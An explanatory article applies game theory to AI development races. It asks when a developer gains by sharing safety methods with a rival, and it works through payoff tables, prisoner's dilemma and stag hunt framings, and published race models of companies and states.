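# Safety investment in an AI race: when sharing safety improvements with a rival beats winning without them

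## The question and the ideas it rests on

A technology race is a contest between developers, which may be companies or states, in which reaching a technology first is worth more than reaching it second. If the technology is dangerous, each developer has to divide its money, staff and computing power between performance and safety, and putting more into safety usually slows it down. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes how this can lead to a "race to the bottom" among companies building artificial intelligence (AI). When one company cuts its safety spending, it gains ground on its competitors, which gives each of them a reason to do the same.

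Safety spending also produces knowledge, and the developer that paid for it must decide who gets it. Suppose companies A and B are each building an AI system that could run research projects without supervision, and A's engineers discover a training method that makes such a system less likely to slip out of its operators' control. A could keep the method for its own system, share it with B by publishing it or sending it directly, or move the engineers from safety work to other tasks to try to finish sooner. A may do better by sharing the method if a failure of B's system would hurt A as well. Otherwise, A has a commercial reason to keep the method or go faster, since a company does not normally gain when a rival's product improves.

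### The argument for sharing

Set out in steps, the case for giving B the method runs as follows.

1. A disaster harms both developers, whichever of them caused it. "Disaster" has to mean an outcome of that kind and nothing milder, because a product recall that hurt only B would probably suit A. Payoff comparisons test how much worse than defeat a disaster must be for this step to carry any weight.
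2. The rival may finish first. If B has four chances in ten of getting there ahead of A, then in those four cases A's fate depends on the safety of B's system. Formal models test how the chance responds to each side's spending, and past races, such as those for nuclear weapons, bear on how well developers judge it.
3. A safety method costs little to copy, compared with what it cost to discover. The conduct of AI developers tests this, along with the awkward matter of what else a developer reveals when it hands a method over.
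4. So a method in the rival's hands also protects its inventor. This follows only if B uses the method and does not spend the added safety on going faster. Models in which the race unfolds over time test that condition, and so do experiments.

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI*, an essay by the researcher Katja Grace, presents a version of this argument as a conversation. Grace asks a friend who favours racing whether the effort would be better spent on safety, since safety work helps everyone end up with a safe system. The friend does not deny this, but answers that the help will be partial, because nobody knows whether the other side will use the research, and that the other side's values are probably worse anyway. Much of the disagreement about sharing is similarly between people who accept that a disaster would harm both sides, but differ over how much of a safety method's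 benefit reaches the rival and how bad it would be to lose to a rival whose system is safe.

The argument covers only whether safety is worth sharing, which is a separate question from whether it is worth funding. If A found its method by accident, sharing it with B can make sense even if A would never have funded the work. Conversely, if A is so far ahead that B has almost no chance of finishing first, A has good reason to invest in safety but little reason to share it, at least if only the winner's system can do harm. Even when both developers use a method, the total risk may stay the same if each relies on it to take chances it would otherwise have avoided. Economists call this risk compensation.

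### Two games

Game theory is the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. A payoff is a number for how good an outcome is overall for one player, here an AI developer. A player's best response is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given the other player's choice. In an equilibrium, every player is making a best response, so none gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may still be bad for every player.

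Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, derived two quite different games from one small model. Two players each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement, a process in which an AI system designs a better successor, which designs a better one again. Starting the process is worth 1 to the player that starts it. It also does an expected damage of *r*, which both players suffer in full. Let *r* be 3/4, and let two such processes do twice the damage of one. The payoffs, with A's first in each pair, are then:

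| | B races | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A refrains** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. If B races, A loses 1/2 by racing and 3/4 by refraining. If B refrains, A gains 1/4 by racing and nothing by refraining. Racing is therefore A's best response whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and end up with −1/2, although both would have had 0 if they had refrained. A promise alone does not help, because each would gain by breaking it.

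The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters who can bring down a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Conitzer arrives at it by raising *r* to 3/2 and supposing that a second process adds no danger to the first. Perhaps such processes always end in ruin or never do, and nobody yet knows which. The payoffs become:

| | B races | B refrains |
|---|---|---|
| **A races** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
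| **A refrains** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Now A does best to refrain if B refrains (0 rather than −1/2) and to race if B races (−1/2 rather than −3/2), so mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria. Conitzer compares mutual racing, the worse of the two, to living in a duplex whose walls may be extremely flammable. A tenant who gives up candles is no safer if the neighbour lights them anyway.

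In a stag hunt, A's best choice depends on how far it trusts B. Askell and colleagues' rule is to weight each payoff by the probability that the other side cooperates. With the numbers above, A should refrain only if it thinks the chance that B will refrain is higher than two-thirds. In the prisoner's dilemma, A should not refrain however much it trusts B. Both changes to the model matter, because if Conitzer had raised *r* to 3/2 but let the dangers go on adding up, refraining would have been best for A whatever B did.

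People disagree about which game AI developers are playing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the usual case for hurrying towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human abilities, as a prisoner's dilemma, and rejects that case. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, calculates when the race changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. It uses *W* for the value of winning with a safe system and *D* for the size of the loss in a disaster, both measured from the outcome in which nobody builds anything. If only the winner's system can cause the disaster, the race becomes a stag hunt once the probability of disaster passes *W*/(*W* + *D*). For someone who thinks a disaster would be nine times as bad as winning would be good, this threshold is 10%. It doesn't depend on how bad losing would be or on the odds of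 finishing first. Holden Karnofsky, of the AI company Anthropic, rejects the prisoner's dilemma for another reason. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he denied that everyone in the industry wants to slow down and merely feels forced to race.

*AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities rushing to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can do the same. The cities are clearly racing, but the horses could hold either treasure or soldiers. Likewise, the fact that developers are racing does not settle the dispute.

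Neither table includes sharing as an option. In Conitzer's model, a safety method would lower *r*. If B will race regardless, a lower *r* for B's system means less damage to A, which is the basic argument for sharing. But *r* also affects whether B races, because making racing less dangerous makes it more attractive.

### Externalities and public goods

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a decision. Askell and colleagues give the example of a possible brake fault that led to a recall of over 8,000 Volkswagens in 2018. The fault could have injured pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people in the cars. A company that bears only part of the harm it does tends to spend too little on preventing it. In older industries, liability law, regulation and wary customers make the company bear much of that cost. Askell and colleagues think this is the most likely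 reason drug makers, who also gain by being early, do not race to the bottom on safety. An AI disaster would be an unusual externality because it would also harm the company's competitor.

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves no less for others and nobody can be excluded from it. A lower chance of disaster fits this definition, since A benefits when B's system becomes safer, whether or not A paid for the improvement. A safety method fits only partly, because any number of developers can use it at once but its inventor can keep it from others. Public goods tend to be undersupplied because whoever pays for them bears the whole cost but considers only their own share of the benefit. Developers might therefore share every safety method they have and still do too little of the research that produces them. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist,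 Siegel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this framework helps with the risks of advanced AI, using climate change, nuclear safety and global health as comparisons.

### Kinds of safety improvement

A safety improvement is a method that lowers the chance of disaster at a given level of performance. When B receives one, the result depends heavily on how it affects B's speed.

Some safety improvements don't reduce performance. One example would be a method that finds a dangerous fault in a finished system and repairs it without changing anything else, provided the work took few resources. This is the easiest case for sharing, because B has every reason to adopt the method and gets no faster by doing so. A still gives something up by sharing it. *On closed-door AI safety research*, a forum post about why AI companies leave some of their safety work unpublished, lists the reputation of being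 "the only safe lab" among the things a company might want to protect.

Other improvements lower the safety tax, which is the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make its system safe. Askell and colleagues give the example of a speed limit on self-driving cars. Better sensors would lower this tax, because the car could then go faster at the same level of risk. In the interview with Wiblin, Karnofsky said that a large part of what a safety-minded company can contribute is to make the tax on safety measures low enough that other companies will adopt them. But B may use the saving to go faster rather than to be safer. The post on closed-door research points out that if a method's tax stays high, its inventor may prefer to hide it, because if it were published, people would ask why the inventor doesn't use it.

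Other safety improvements have a capability spillover, meaning that they also raise the performance of whoever adopts them. The standard example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers developed it to make models do what people want, but it also made chatbots good enough to sell, and the income helped fund more capabilities research. Sharing a method like this may make B both safer and faster, and the inventor cannot easily separate the two effects. *On closed-door AI safety research* describes this example as a grey area and suggests that much other safety research is one too. If so, methods that only reduce danger, like the one at the start of this section, may be fairly rare.

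### Companies and states

A company that loses a race usually survives. It may even do well in second place, because it can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and the race may never end, so that whoever leads has to keep defending the lead. For Askell and colleagues, companies cooperate by keeping their safety spending at an acceptable level, and they can still compete on everything else. Rival companies can have a common interest even if they care only about profit. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms and gives them a reason for restraint by assuming that a disaster ends the profits of both. A smaller accident can have a similar but weaker effect. After the Three Mile Island accident, the American nuclear power industry set up and paid for a body that evaluates plants and shares the results across the industry, as OpenAI's *Why responsible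 AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) recounts.

No court can enforce a bargain between states, and defeat may mean subordination. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, give each state three possible outcomes: a safe win, a safe loss and a catastrophe that ruins everyone. The value of a safe loss depends on how much the winner takes. *International Races for Risky Technologies* (2022) adds that the more hostile two states are, the more reason they have to cut corners. Enmity also weakens the argument for sharing, because a state that dreads its rival's safe victory nearly as much as a catastrophe gains little by helping that rival win safely.

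States may also bargain with more than safety methods. In *The IAEA Solution*, a model named after the International Atomic Energy Agency, a leader shares other technical discoveries with a laggard if the laggard stays out of the dangerous technology. This differs from giving away a safety method, where the developer expects its rival to keep racing.

Companies and states are hard to separate in practice. Governments care which country's companies are ahead, and the people making the decisions have personal stakes. Grace wrote in Time in 2023 that most people may not much mind whether Meta beats Microsoft, but researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might.

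### What each kind of evidence can show

Fudenberg and Koh assume that a disaster would strike both firms, and their model shows how much restraint this leads to and under what conditions. Their results are not evidence for the assumption itself.

Experiments show how people choose in a simplified race whose payoffs the experimenters have set. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the unsafe choice earns more points in every round, whatever the other player does. Over a whole game, two players who are always safe can expect 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe would expect 68 each if their choices carried no risk, but unsafe play builds up a chance of losing everything, and once that chance passes about 13%, they can expect fewer points than the safe pair. Behaviour in such a game is good evidence about temptation, but weaker evidence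 about what a company's board or a government would do with years to think and far more at stake.

Historical cases and the current conduct of AI developers involve real stakes, which experiments lack. But they also involve particular conditions, such as wartime secrecy or a small group of scientists who already knew one another, and the effects of these conditions are hard to separate from the effect of sharing. When developers shared a method and no disaster followed, the record usually does not show whether one would have happened without sharing.

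## Comparing the payoffs: a safe race against an unsafe win

The argument for sharing depends on how a developer values three outcomes: winning safely, losing to a rival whose system is safe, and disaster. Nobody has measured these values, so this example uses invented ones. A safe win is worth W = 10, a safe loss is worth L = 2, a disaster is worth D = −50, and a world in which nobody builds the technology is worth 0. A developer with these payoffs thinks a disaster is five times as bad as a safe win is good. It also mildly prefers losing to a safe rival over nobody having the technology.

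Suppose a win is worth 10 to a developer, a loss is worth 2, and a disaster is worth −50 to both. Suppose also that A can guarantee a win by cutting corners on safety, but that doing so creates a 20% chance of disaster. A's expected payoff, the average of the possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−50) = −2. B's is 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × (−50) = −8.4. If both developers instead use a safety method that lowers the risk to 5%, and each has an even chance of winning, each developer's expected payoff is 0.95 × (0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2) + 0.05 × (−50) = 3.2. A therefore does better in the safe race, even though it gives up a guaranteed win.

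The ranking reverses when both risks are small. If cutting corners brings a 5% risk and the safe race a 1% risk, the certain win is worth 7 and the even race 5.44. Safety now cuts the risk by a factor of five instead of four, but it removes only four percentage points instead of fifteen, too little to make up for the lost certainty of winning. If the safe race still carries a 5% risk, the certain win is better as long as its own risk is below about 11.3%. Two people who agree on every payoff can therefore disagree about racing if one puts the risk of a hurried system at 5% and the other at 20%.

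A spreadsheet accompanying Katja Grace's essay for AI Impacts makes a similar comparison. Two players divide their effort between safety and capabilities, and part of each player's safety work also protects the other. Grace chose settings that sound favourable to racing. An unaligned system, meaning one that does not pursue the goals its builders intended, has only a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking in a mediocre future. The rival spends nothing on safety and gets only half the benefit of the other player's safety work. A player's chance of winning falls from 50% to zero as it moves from no safety work to full safety work. The best choice in the model was still to put everything into safety, because getting the rival halfway to full safety was worth more than the chance of winning. But Grace's settings also make losing to a safe rival less bad than in the example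 above, where a safe loss is worth a fifth of a safe win. In her model, a rival with an aligned system falls short of the best outcome only 5% of the time.

### Keeping the method

The comparison between −2 and 3.2 leaves out an option. A could use the safety method, keep it from B, and win. If A is certain to win this way, its expected payoff is 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−50) = 7, which is higher than both other figures.

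So the original comparison supports investing in safety, even if that means giving up a certain victory. Sharing safety improvements with B needs a further argument, since it is worthwhile only because B may win.

To see when sharing pays, let *q* be A's chance of winning if it keeps the method, and *d* the amount by which that chance falls if it shares. (The method might also make B faster, for example.) Sharing lowers the risk from B's system from *p* to *s*. Let V_A be A's expected payoff when A wins, and V_B its expected payoff when B wins without the method. If A keeps the method, it can expect:

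*q*V_A + (1 − *q*)V_B

If A shares, a win for B becomes less dangerous. In a fraction *p* − *s* of the cases in which B wins, a safe loss replaces a disaster, which improves A's payoff by L − D each time. A can therefore expect:

(*q* − *d*)V_A + (1 − *q* + *d*)[V_B + (*p* − *s*)(L − D)]

Subtracting one from the other gives A's gain from sharing:

**(1 − *q* + *d*)(*p* − *s*)(L − D) − *d*(V_A − V_B)**

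The part before the minus sign is the chance that B wins, times the fall in B's risk, times the difference between a safe loss and a disaster. The part after the minus sign is what A gives up by winning less often.

Suppose the two start level, so *q* = 0.5, and sharing lowers A's chance of winning by ten percentage points, so *d* = 0.1. The method cuts B's risk from 20% to 5%, and the risk from A's own system is already 5%. Then V_A is 7, V_B is −8.4, and the gain from sharing is 0.6 × 0.15 × 52 − 0.1 × 15.4 = 3.14. A's expected payoff is −0.7 if it keeps the method to itself and 2.44 if it shares.

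With these numbers, A should share even if doing so meant certain defeat, because losing to a rival with a 5% risk is worth −0.6, slightly better than the −0.7 from keeping the method. But if sharing still lowers A's chance of winning by ten percentage points, keeping the method is better once A's chance of winning without sharing is above about 90%. A developer could therefore favour sharing while it is level with its rival and oppose it after pulling ahead, without any change in its values.

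The same arithmetic applies to safety improvements that A keeps to itself. At even odds, cutting the risk of A's own system by fifteen points is worth 0.5 × 0.15 × 60 = 4.5 to A. Cutting the risk of B's system by the same amount is worth 0.5 × 0.15 × 52 = 3.9, before subtracting any loss from a lower chance of winning. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, urge the United States to pursue both unilateral and cooperative safety efforts, and at these payoffs the two are worth nearly the same. Unilateral efforts have the practical advantage of requiring nothing from the rival.

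In the formula, *s* has to be B's risk after B has responded to the gift, which may be higher than A hoped if B uses the method to go faster. The formula also leaves open whether a losing developer's system could cause a disaster. If it could, A would have a reason to share even when it was certain to win.

### How bad it is to lose

People disagree most about the value of L. The table repeats the calculations with lower values of L and everything else unchanged. The certain win at 20% risk is worth −2 to A in every row.

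| Value of a safe loss (L) | Even race at 5% risk | Gain from sharing if it costs no chance of winning | Gain from sharing if it costs ten points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.2 | 3.9 | 3.14 |
| −10 | −2.5 | 3.0 | 1.1 |
| −25 | −9.6 | 1.9 | −1.45 |
| −50 | −21.5 | 0 | −5.7 |

In the last row, A thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster, so L − D is zero and A gains nothing by making B safer. If sharing also reduces A's chance of winning, A should refuse. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman call this kind of hostility "enmity" in their model of an AI race.

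In the row for −10, losing is as bad as winning is good, and A prefers a certain unsafe win (−2) to an even chance in a safe race (−2.5). A still gains by sharing, because without sharing it faces a race in which an unsafe B wins half the time, rather than a certain win. The safe race becomes worse than the certain unsafe win when L falls below about −9, but sharing that lowers A's chance of winning by ten percentage points still benefits A until L is about −16.5, a third as bad as disaster.

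*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) gives an example in which L is as low as it can be, because the United States rates a Chinese victory as no better than losing control of the AI. The United States believes that building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, carries a 10% chance of losing control. It also believes there is a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. A state that cares above all about its own survival will then build, since 10% is less than 20%. Katzke and Futerman contrast this with the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to take the chance that the first atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere.

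Part of the disagreement is about facts. If the winner can dominate everyone else, L is low. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others' view that espionage would make any lead short-lived. If either is right, the loser keeps much of its security and L is higher. The rest is about values. In the AI Impacts dialogue, Grace suggests that almost any group of humans with access to vast intelligence would have a similar chance of creating a very good world. The friend replies that the other side might be more foolish and permanently lock in a badly thought-out version of its values.

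### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The sharing condition assumes that B is racing. Whether A and B could both stop is another matter, and it depends on different payoffs. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* compares building superintelligence with not building it at all. Applied to the invented payoffs, with the same risk whichever developer wins, the post's model gives A the following:

| Risk of disaster | A races alone | Both race | Both refrain | A refrains alone | Game |
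|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 7 | 3.2 | 0 | −0.6 | Deadlock |
| 12% | 2.8 | −0.72 | 0 | −4.24 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 20% | −2 | −5.2 | 0 | −8.4 | Stag hunt |

The post calls a game "deadlock" when both sides prefer a race to mutual restraint, so there is no dilemma. Deadlock occurs here because the gain from winning is larger than the loss from losing. The post's main model assumes the two are equal, so deadlock does not occur there.

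The game becomes a stag hunt when the risk of disaster reaches W/(W + |D|), or 10/60, which is about 17%. If B refrains, A can either refrain and get nothing or race and be certain to win, at the given risk of disaster. L doesn't affect this choice, so the threshold depends only on W and D. If B races, A faces the same risk of disaster whatever it does, and refraining would only give up its chance of the prize, so racing is always the best response.

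L still affects how much A has to trust B. At a 20% risk and L = 2, A should refrain if it thinks B is more than about 62% likely to refrain. If A thinks losing is as bad as disaster, the threshold rises to 92%. So the post is right that fear of defeat never turns this stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can easily stop anyone from risking restraint.

The ratio of D to W is also open to dispute. A reader replied to the post that a decision-maker who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. If that makes W as large as the loss in a disaster, the threshold rises to 50%. The "safety-or-suicide race" in Grace's essay for AI Impacts also makes W equal to D. Each side has ten units to lose, building costs one unit, and a lone builder that survives takes everything the other side has. Grace sets the risk at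 50%, which makes the game a stag hunt, but it would become an arms race if the risk fell below 45%. Grace says the numbers are made up and that human extinction would be far worse relative to the costs of research.

#### Fast and slow races

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), from the American research institute RAND, frames the choice differently. It assumes that one of two countries will certainly build AGI, so each chooses between a normal pace and a faster one with less attention to risk. If both go at the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. A country that keeps to the normal pace while the other accelerates has a lower chance, *x*. Any acceleration reduces each country's payoff by *c*, whoever wins.

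If W and L are the payoffs of coming first and second, a country that accelerates alone gains (0.5 − *x*)(W − L) and loses *c*. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain is larger than *c*, and a stag hunt if it is smaller. When the other country is already accelerating, a country loses *c* whatever it does, so going slowly only makes it more likely to come second.

The comparison at the start of this section's example, −2 against 3.2, is an extreme case of this model in which acceleration makes victory certain. Accelerating can gain a country at most half of W − L, or 4, while raising the risk from 5% to 20% lowers its expected payoff by at least 8.4. The invented payoffs therefore produce a stag hunt, despite the RAND paper's title. With risks of 5% and 1%, where the unsafe win came out ahead, they produce a prisoner's dilemma if a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of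 winning from 50% to about 80% or more.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that one country's acceleration causes all the damage. If a second accelerating country added to the danger, which Abraham and colleagues suggest later models might allow for, holding back could be worthwhile even against a rival that was racing. They also assume that the two countries agree about the risks.

In a second version of the RAND model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn returns from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to sustain if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and ordinary AI pays better at the normal pace. A threat to accelerate forever after one breach can then deter cheating, if each country can see what the other is doing. By contrast, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published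 by RAND, finds that repeated play sharpens the competition, as do new "wonder weapons" and the possibility of a pre-emptive strike. Root starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but each side's best policy is to sabotage the other. Conditions for cooperation can appear only when Root adds existential and systemic risks that build up over time. The effect of repetition evidently depends on what the players can do to each other between rounds.

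#### A moratorium out of self-interest

Roussel and colleagues give a safe win a value of 1 and let the loss from a catastrophe be any multiple of that. Each state either pauses, which removes the risk of catastrophe, or races at a 15% risk, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers. Racing also improves a state's chance of winning, but it helps less when it is more uncertain that anyone can build superintelligence.

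The paper's formulas give two thresholds for each state. For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty, a mutual pause becomes stable when a catastrophe is more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. A state should pause while the other races only if a catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad as winning is good. Between those values, the states are in the paper's "Trust world", a stag hunt. Doubling the uncertainty lowers the thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2. The payoffs of 10, 2 and −50 put two evenly matched states in the Trust world at the lower uncertainty.

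When one state is ahead, a fourth pattern can appear beside the stag hunt, the unavoidable race and the safe harmony in which both states pause. In this pattern, which the paper calls Subversion, the leader pauses and the laggard races. Suppose uncertainty is low and the leader has an 88% chance of winning if both states behave alike. The leader should pause, even if the laggard races, once a catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The laggard should keep racing until a catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad. Between those two thresholds, the leader pauses while the laggard races, and the laggard's chance of winning rises from 12% to 38%. A cautious leader in this position has an unusually strong reason to share its safety methods, although the model doesn't include that option.

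These results generously assume that a pause makes superintelligence perfectly safe and that one of the states still gets the prize. The "moratorium" is therefore closer to the safe race in the invented example than to a world in which nobody builds the technology. A state that expected a real moratorium to leave some risk, or to postpone the benefits for decades, would agree only if the perceived cost of catastrophe were higher. Roussel and colleagues argue that this cost is rising, citing opinion polls, open letters and the safety institutes that governments set up from 2023. These are signs of concern, but they are little evidence of how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat.

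#### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman begin with the assumptions of those who advocate racing, which are that superintelligence gives the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and care most about survival. They argue that these assumptions also make racing extremely dangerous. A military advantage is decisive only if it arrives too suddenly for rivals to catch up and is strong enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. A system that improved that quickly would be especially hard to control, and a rival that saw it coming would have a reason to attack the project before it was finished. Even if the winner kept control, the few people in charge of the system would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their country.

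Katzke and Futerman conclude that each state would prefer not to race if it could be sure the other would not, which makes the race a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their table, each state gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one cooperates, it gets 2 and the one that races gets 0, as printed, so cooperating would always be best and trust would be irrelevant. These last two figures appear to be reversed, and swapping them produces the game the text describes.

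With that correction, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will. This fits Katzke and Futerman's claim that verification could be "far from perfect". But the threshold is this low only because a state that refrains while its rival races gets 0, just one less than if both race. Katzke and Futerman treat being at an adversary's mercy as a worst case. If that outcome were worth −10, a state should cooperate only if it thinks the chance that the other will is above 58%.

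Their argument for restraint can still hold when the argument for sharing fails. A state that considers a rival's victory as bad as disaster gains nothing from the rival's safety, but it may prefer that nobody builds superintelligence.

### The case for racing

The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues for racing in "The Free World Must Prevail," part of *Situational Awareness*. He expects superintelligence to give a decisive military advantage, which authoritarian states could use to conquer the world and enforce total control at home. Those outcomes would make L very low. He also thinks a lead is good for safety, because countries in a tight race will abandon caution, while a country with a healthy lead has a margin for error.

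This second point supports the option that the headline comparison left out, in which the leader uses its lead to make its system safe and then wins. In the invented example, that leader can expect 7, but only if its lead is secure. Rendall and colleagues point out that at most one country can win, and it may not be the United States. A country that fears defeat might also go to war. They doubt that any state would attack a nuclear power over a technology its leaders still regard as science fiction, but they think an attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed. If the leader's chance of winning is 80% and L is 2, sharing is still the better choice even if it means losing ten points. Aschenbrenner's low value for L therefore does more to rule out sharing than the lead does.

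Aschenbrenner also rejects a treaty. In a passage that *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* quotes, he calls any arms control equilibrium around superintelligence "extremely unstable", because of the incentive to break out and the fear that others will do so. If a side would gain by breaking out even when the other complies, the race is a prisoner's dilemma, and a treaty needs penalties. But inspections may be enough if fear is the only reason to break out, because the race is then a stag hunt.

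Hunter Ash, also quoted in the post, argues that the comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because building AGI is the same act as "firing" it, whereas a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them. A country that kept to a treaty would have nothing to retaliate with if its rival secretly built a safe system. Ash concludes that restraint makes sense only if the probability of doom is well above 50%. The post answers that the threshold is 50% only for someone who thinks doom is exactly as bad as winning is good, and that above the threshold neither side wants to build alone, so there is nothing to deter. Ash's point about secrecy is still serious, because a country that would be helpless after a successful breach will want strong assurance beforehand that its rival is complying.

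Assurance carries its own risks. Katzke and Futerman draw on work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because it is hard to design inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance without revealing so much that they endanger the country being inspected. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence is a favourable case for inspection, since a project to build it would need the largest data centres and could be distinguished from most civilian AI. They add that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites, or if better algorithms made training much cheaper.

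A treaty can also fail because each side trusts itself too much. In Time, Grace imagined a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, and one person who decides to sprint because "I bet I can sprint more carefully than Bob". Suppose the true risk is 20% for both developers, but each believes its own system has a risk of only 5%. Each then expects 7 from racing alone, −0.7 if both race and 0 if neither does. Both believe they are in a prisoner's dilemma, although with accurate beliefs they would be in a stag hunt. Evidence about the risk could therefore encourage restraint as much as inspections could.

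Grace (2026) doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. *An easy coordination problem?* asks what exactly the difficulty is when some of the people supposedly trapped in the race are themselves warning of a huge and imminent danger. The earlier essay for AI Impacts notes that if only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is in an excellent position to propose that both slow down. This works only if the American government would prefer mutual restraint to winning. Aschenbrenner's argument gives it reasons to want a treaty if it could rely on one, and a long lead if it could not.

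## Models in which each side chooses its safety once

The payoff comparisons treated the risks as fixed, but developers in a race set the risks themselves while guessing what the others will do. In the simplest models of this, each developer chooses its level of safety once and cannot react to the others' choices. These models matter for sharing because a safety method changes the choice of every developer that has it.

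### Racing to the precipice

Much of the later work starts from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013), which models a race between teams to create the first AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, and chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. A team that is far enough ahead in capability can be careful and still win, but a weaker team can win only by taking fewer precautions than its stronger rivals. The winner's system works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Once a team has won, the losers' safety levels don't affect the probability of disaster, because only the winner's system runs.

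A team gets 1 if its own system works, 1 − *e* if a rival's system works and 0 if there is a disaster, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The earlier payoffs of 10, 2 and −50 correspond to an enmity of 8/60, or about 0.13, because losing to a safe rival costs 8 of the 60 points that separate a safe win from a disaster.

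#### The temptation to undercut

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, write out the winner's and losers' payoffs separately, which makes the runner-up's decision easy to follow. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can stay behind and expect (1 − *e*)*s*. Or it can undercut the leader. To get the higher score it has to make up the gap by being less safe, so its own safety must be just below *s* − Δ. It then wins, and can expect almost *s* − Δ. Undercutting pays if

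*s* − Δ > (1 − *e*)*s*, or equivalently *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader therefore chooses *s* = Δ/*e*, the highest level that does not tempt the runner-up. If Δ is at least as large as *e*, the leader can be completely safe.

If two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety is its lead divided by the enmity, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. The runner-up then expects a payoff of 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 if it stays behind and slightly less if it cuts its safety enough to win. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the runner-up could have won with a level just under 0.4, for an expected payoff just under 0.4 instead of the 0.3 from staying behind. The leader's expected payoff is 0.4 and the runner-up's is 0.2, compared with 1 and 0.5 if both had been completely safe.

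With an enmity of 0.13, the same lead would be enough for complete safety. But if the two teams are exactly level, the formula gives a safety level of zero, which makes disaster certain, however slight their enmity.

#### Giving the runner-up a safety method

Armstrong and colleagues do not include a safety method that teams could share, but their reasoning extends to one. Suppose a method reduces the amount that each unit of safety takes off a team's score from 1 to 0.8. If only the leader in the example has it, the leader's safety rises from 0.4 to 0.67. If both teams have it, the leader's safety rises only to 0.5, because the runner-up can overtake without giving up as much of its own safety. Sharing leaves both teams worse off than if the leader had kept the method, but better off than if nobody had found it.

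The reverse is true when the runner-up makes the discovery. If it keeps the method, it becomes a stronger competitor and the leader's safety falls to 0.33. Sharing the method with the leader raises the leader's safety to 0.5 and the runner-up's expected payoff from 0.17 to 0.25.

So in this version of the race, the laggard should share improvements that make safety easier to achieve with the leader, but not the reverse. This conflicts with the payoff comparison, in which sharing was worthwhile only because the rival might win. Here the leader always wins, so sharing affects only the pressure the leader faces.

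#### More teams, more enmity, more information

Armstrong and colleagues calculate the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random from between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, teams differ greatly in capability and gain little by skimping on safety. The table applies their formulas with μ = 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
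|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

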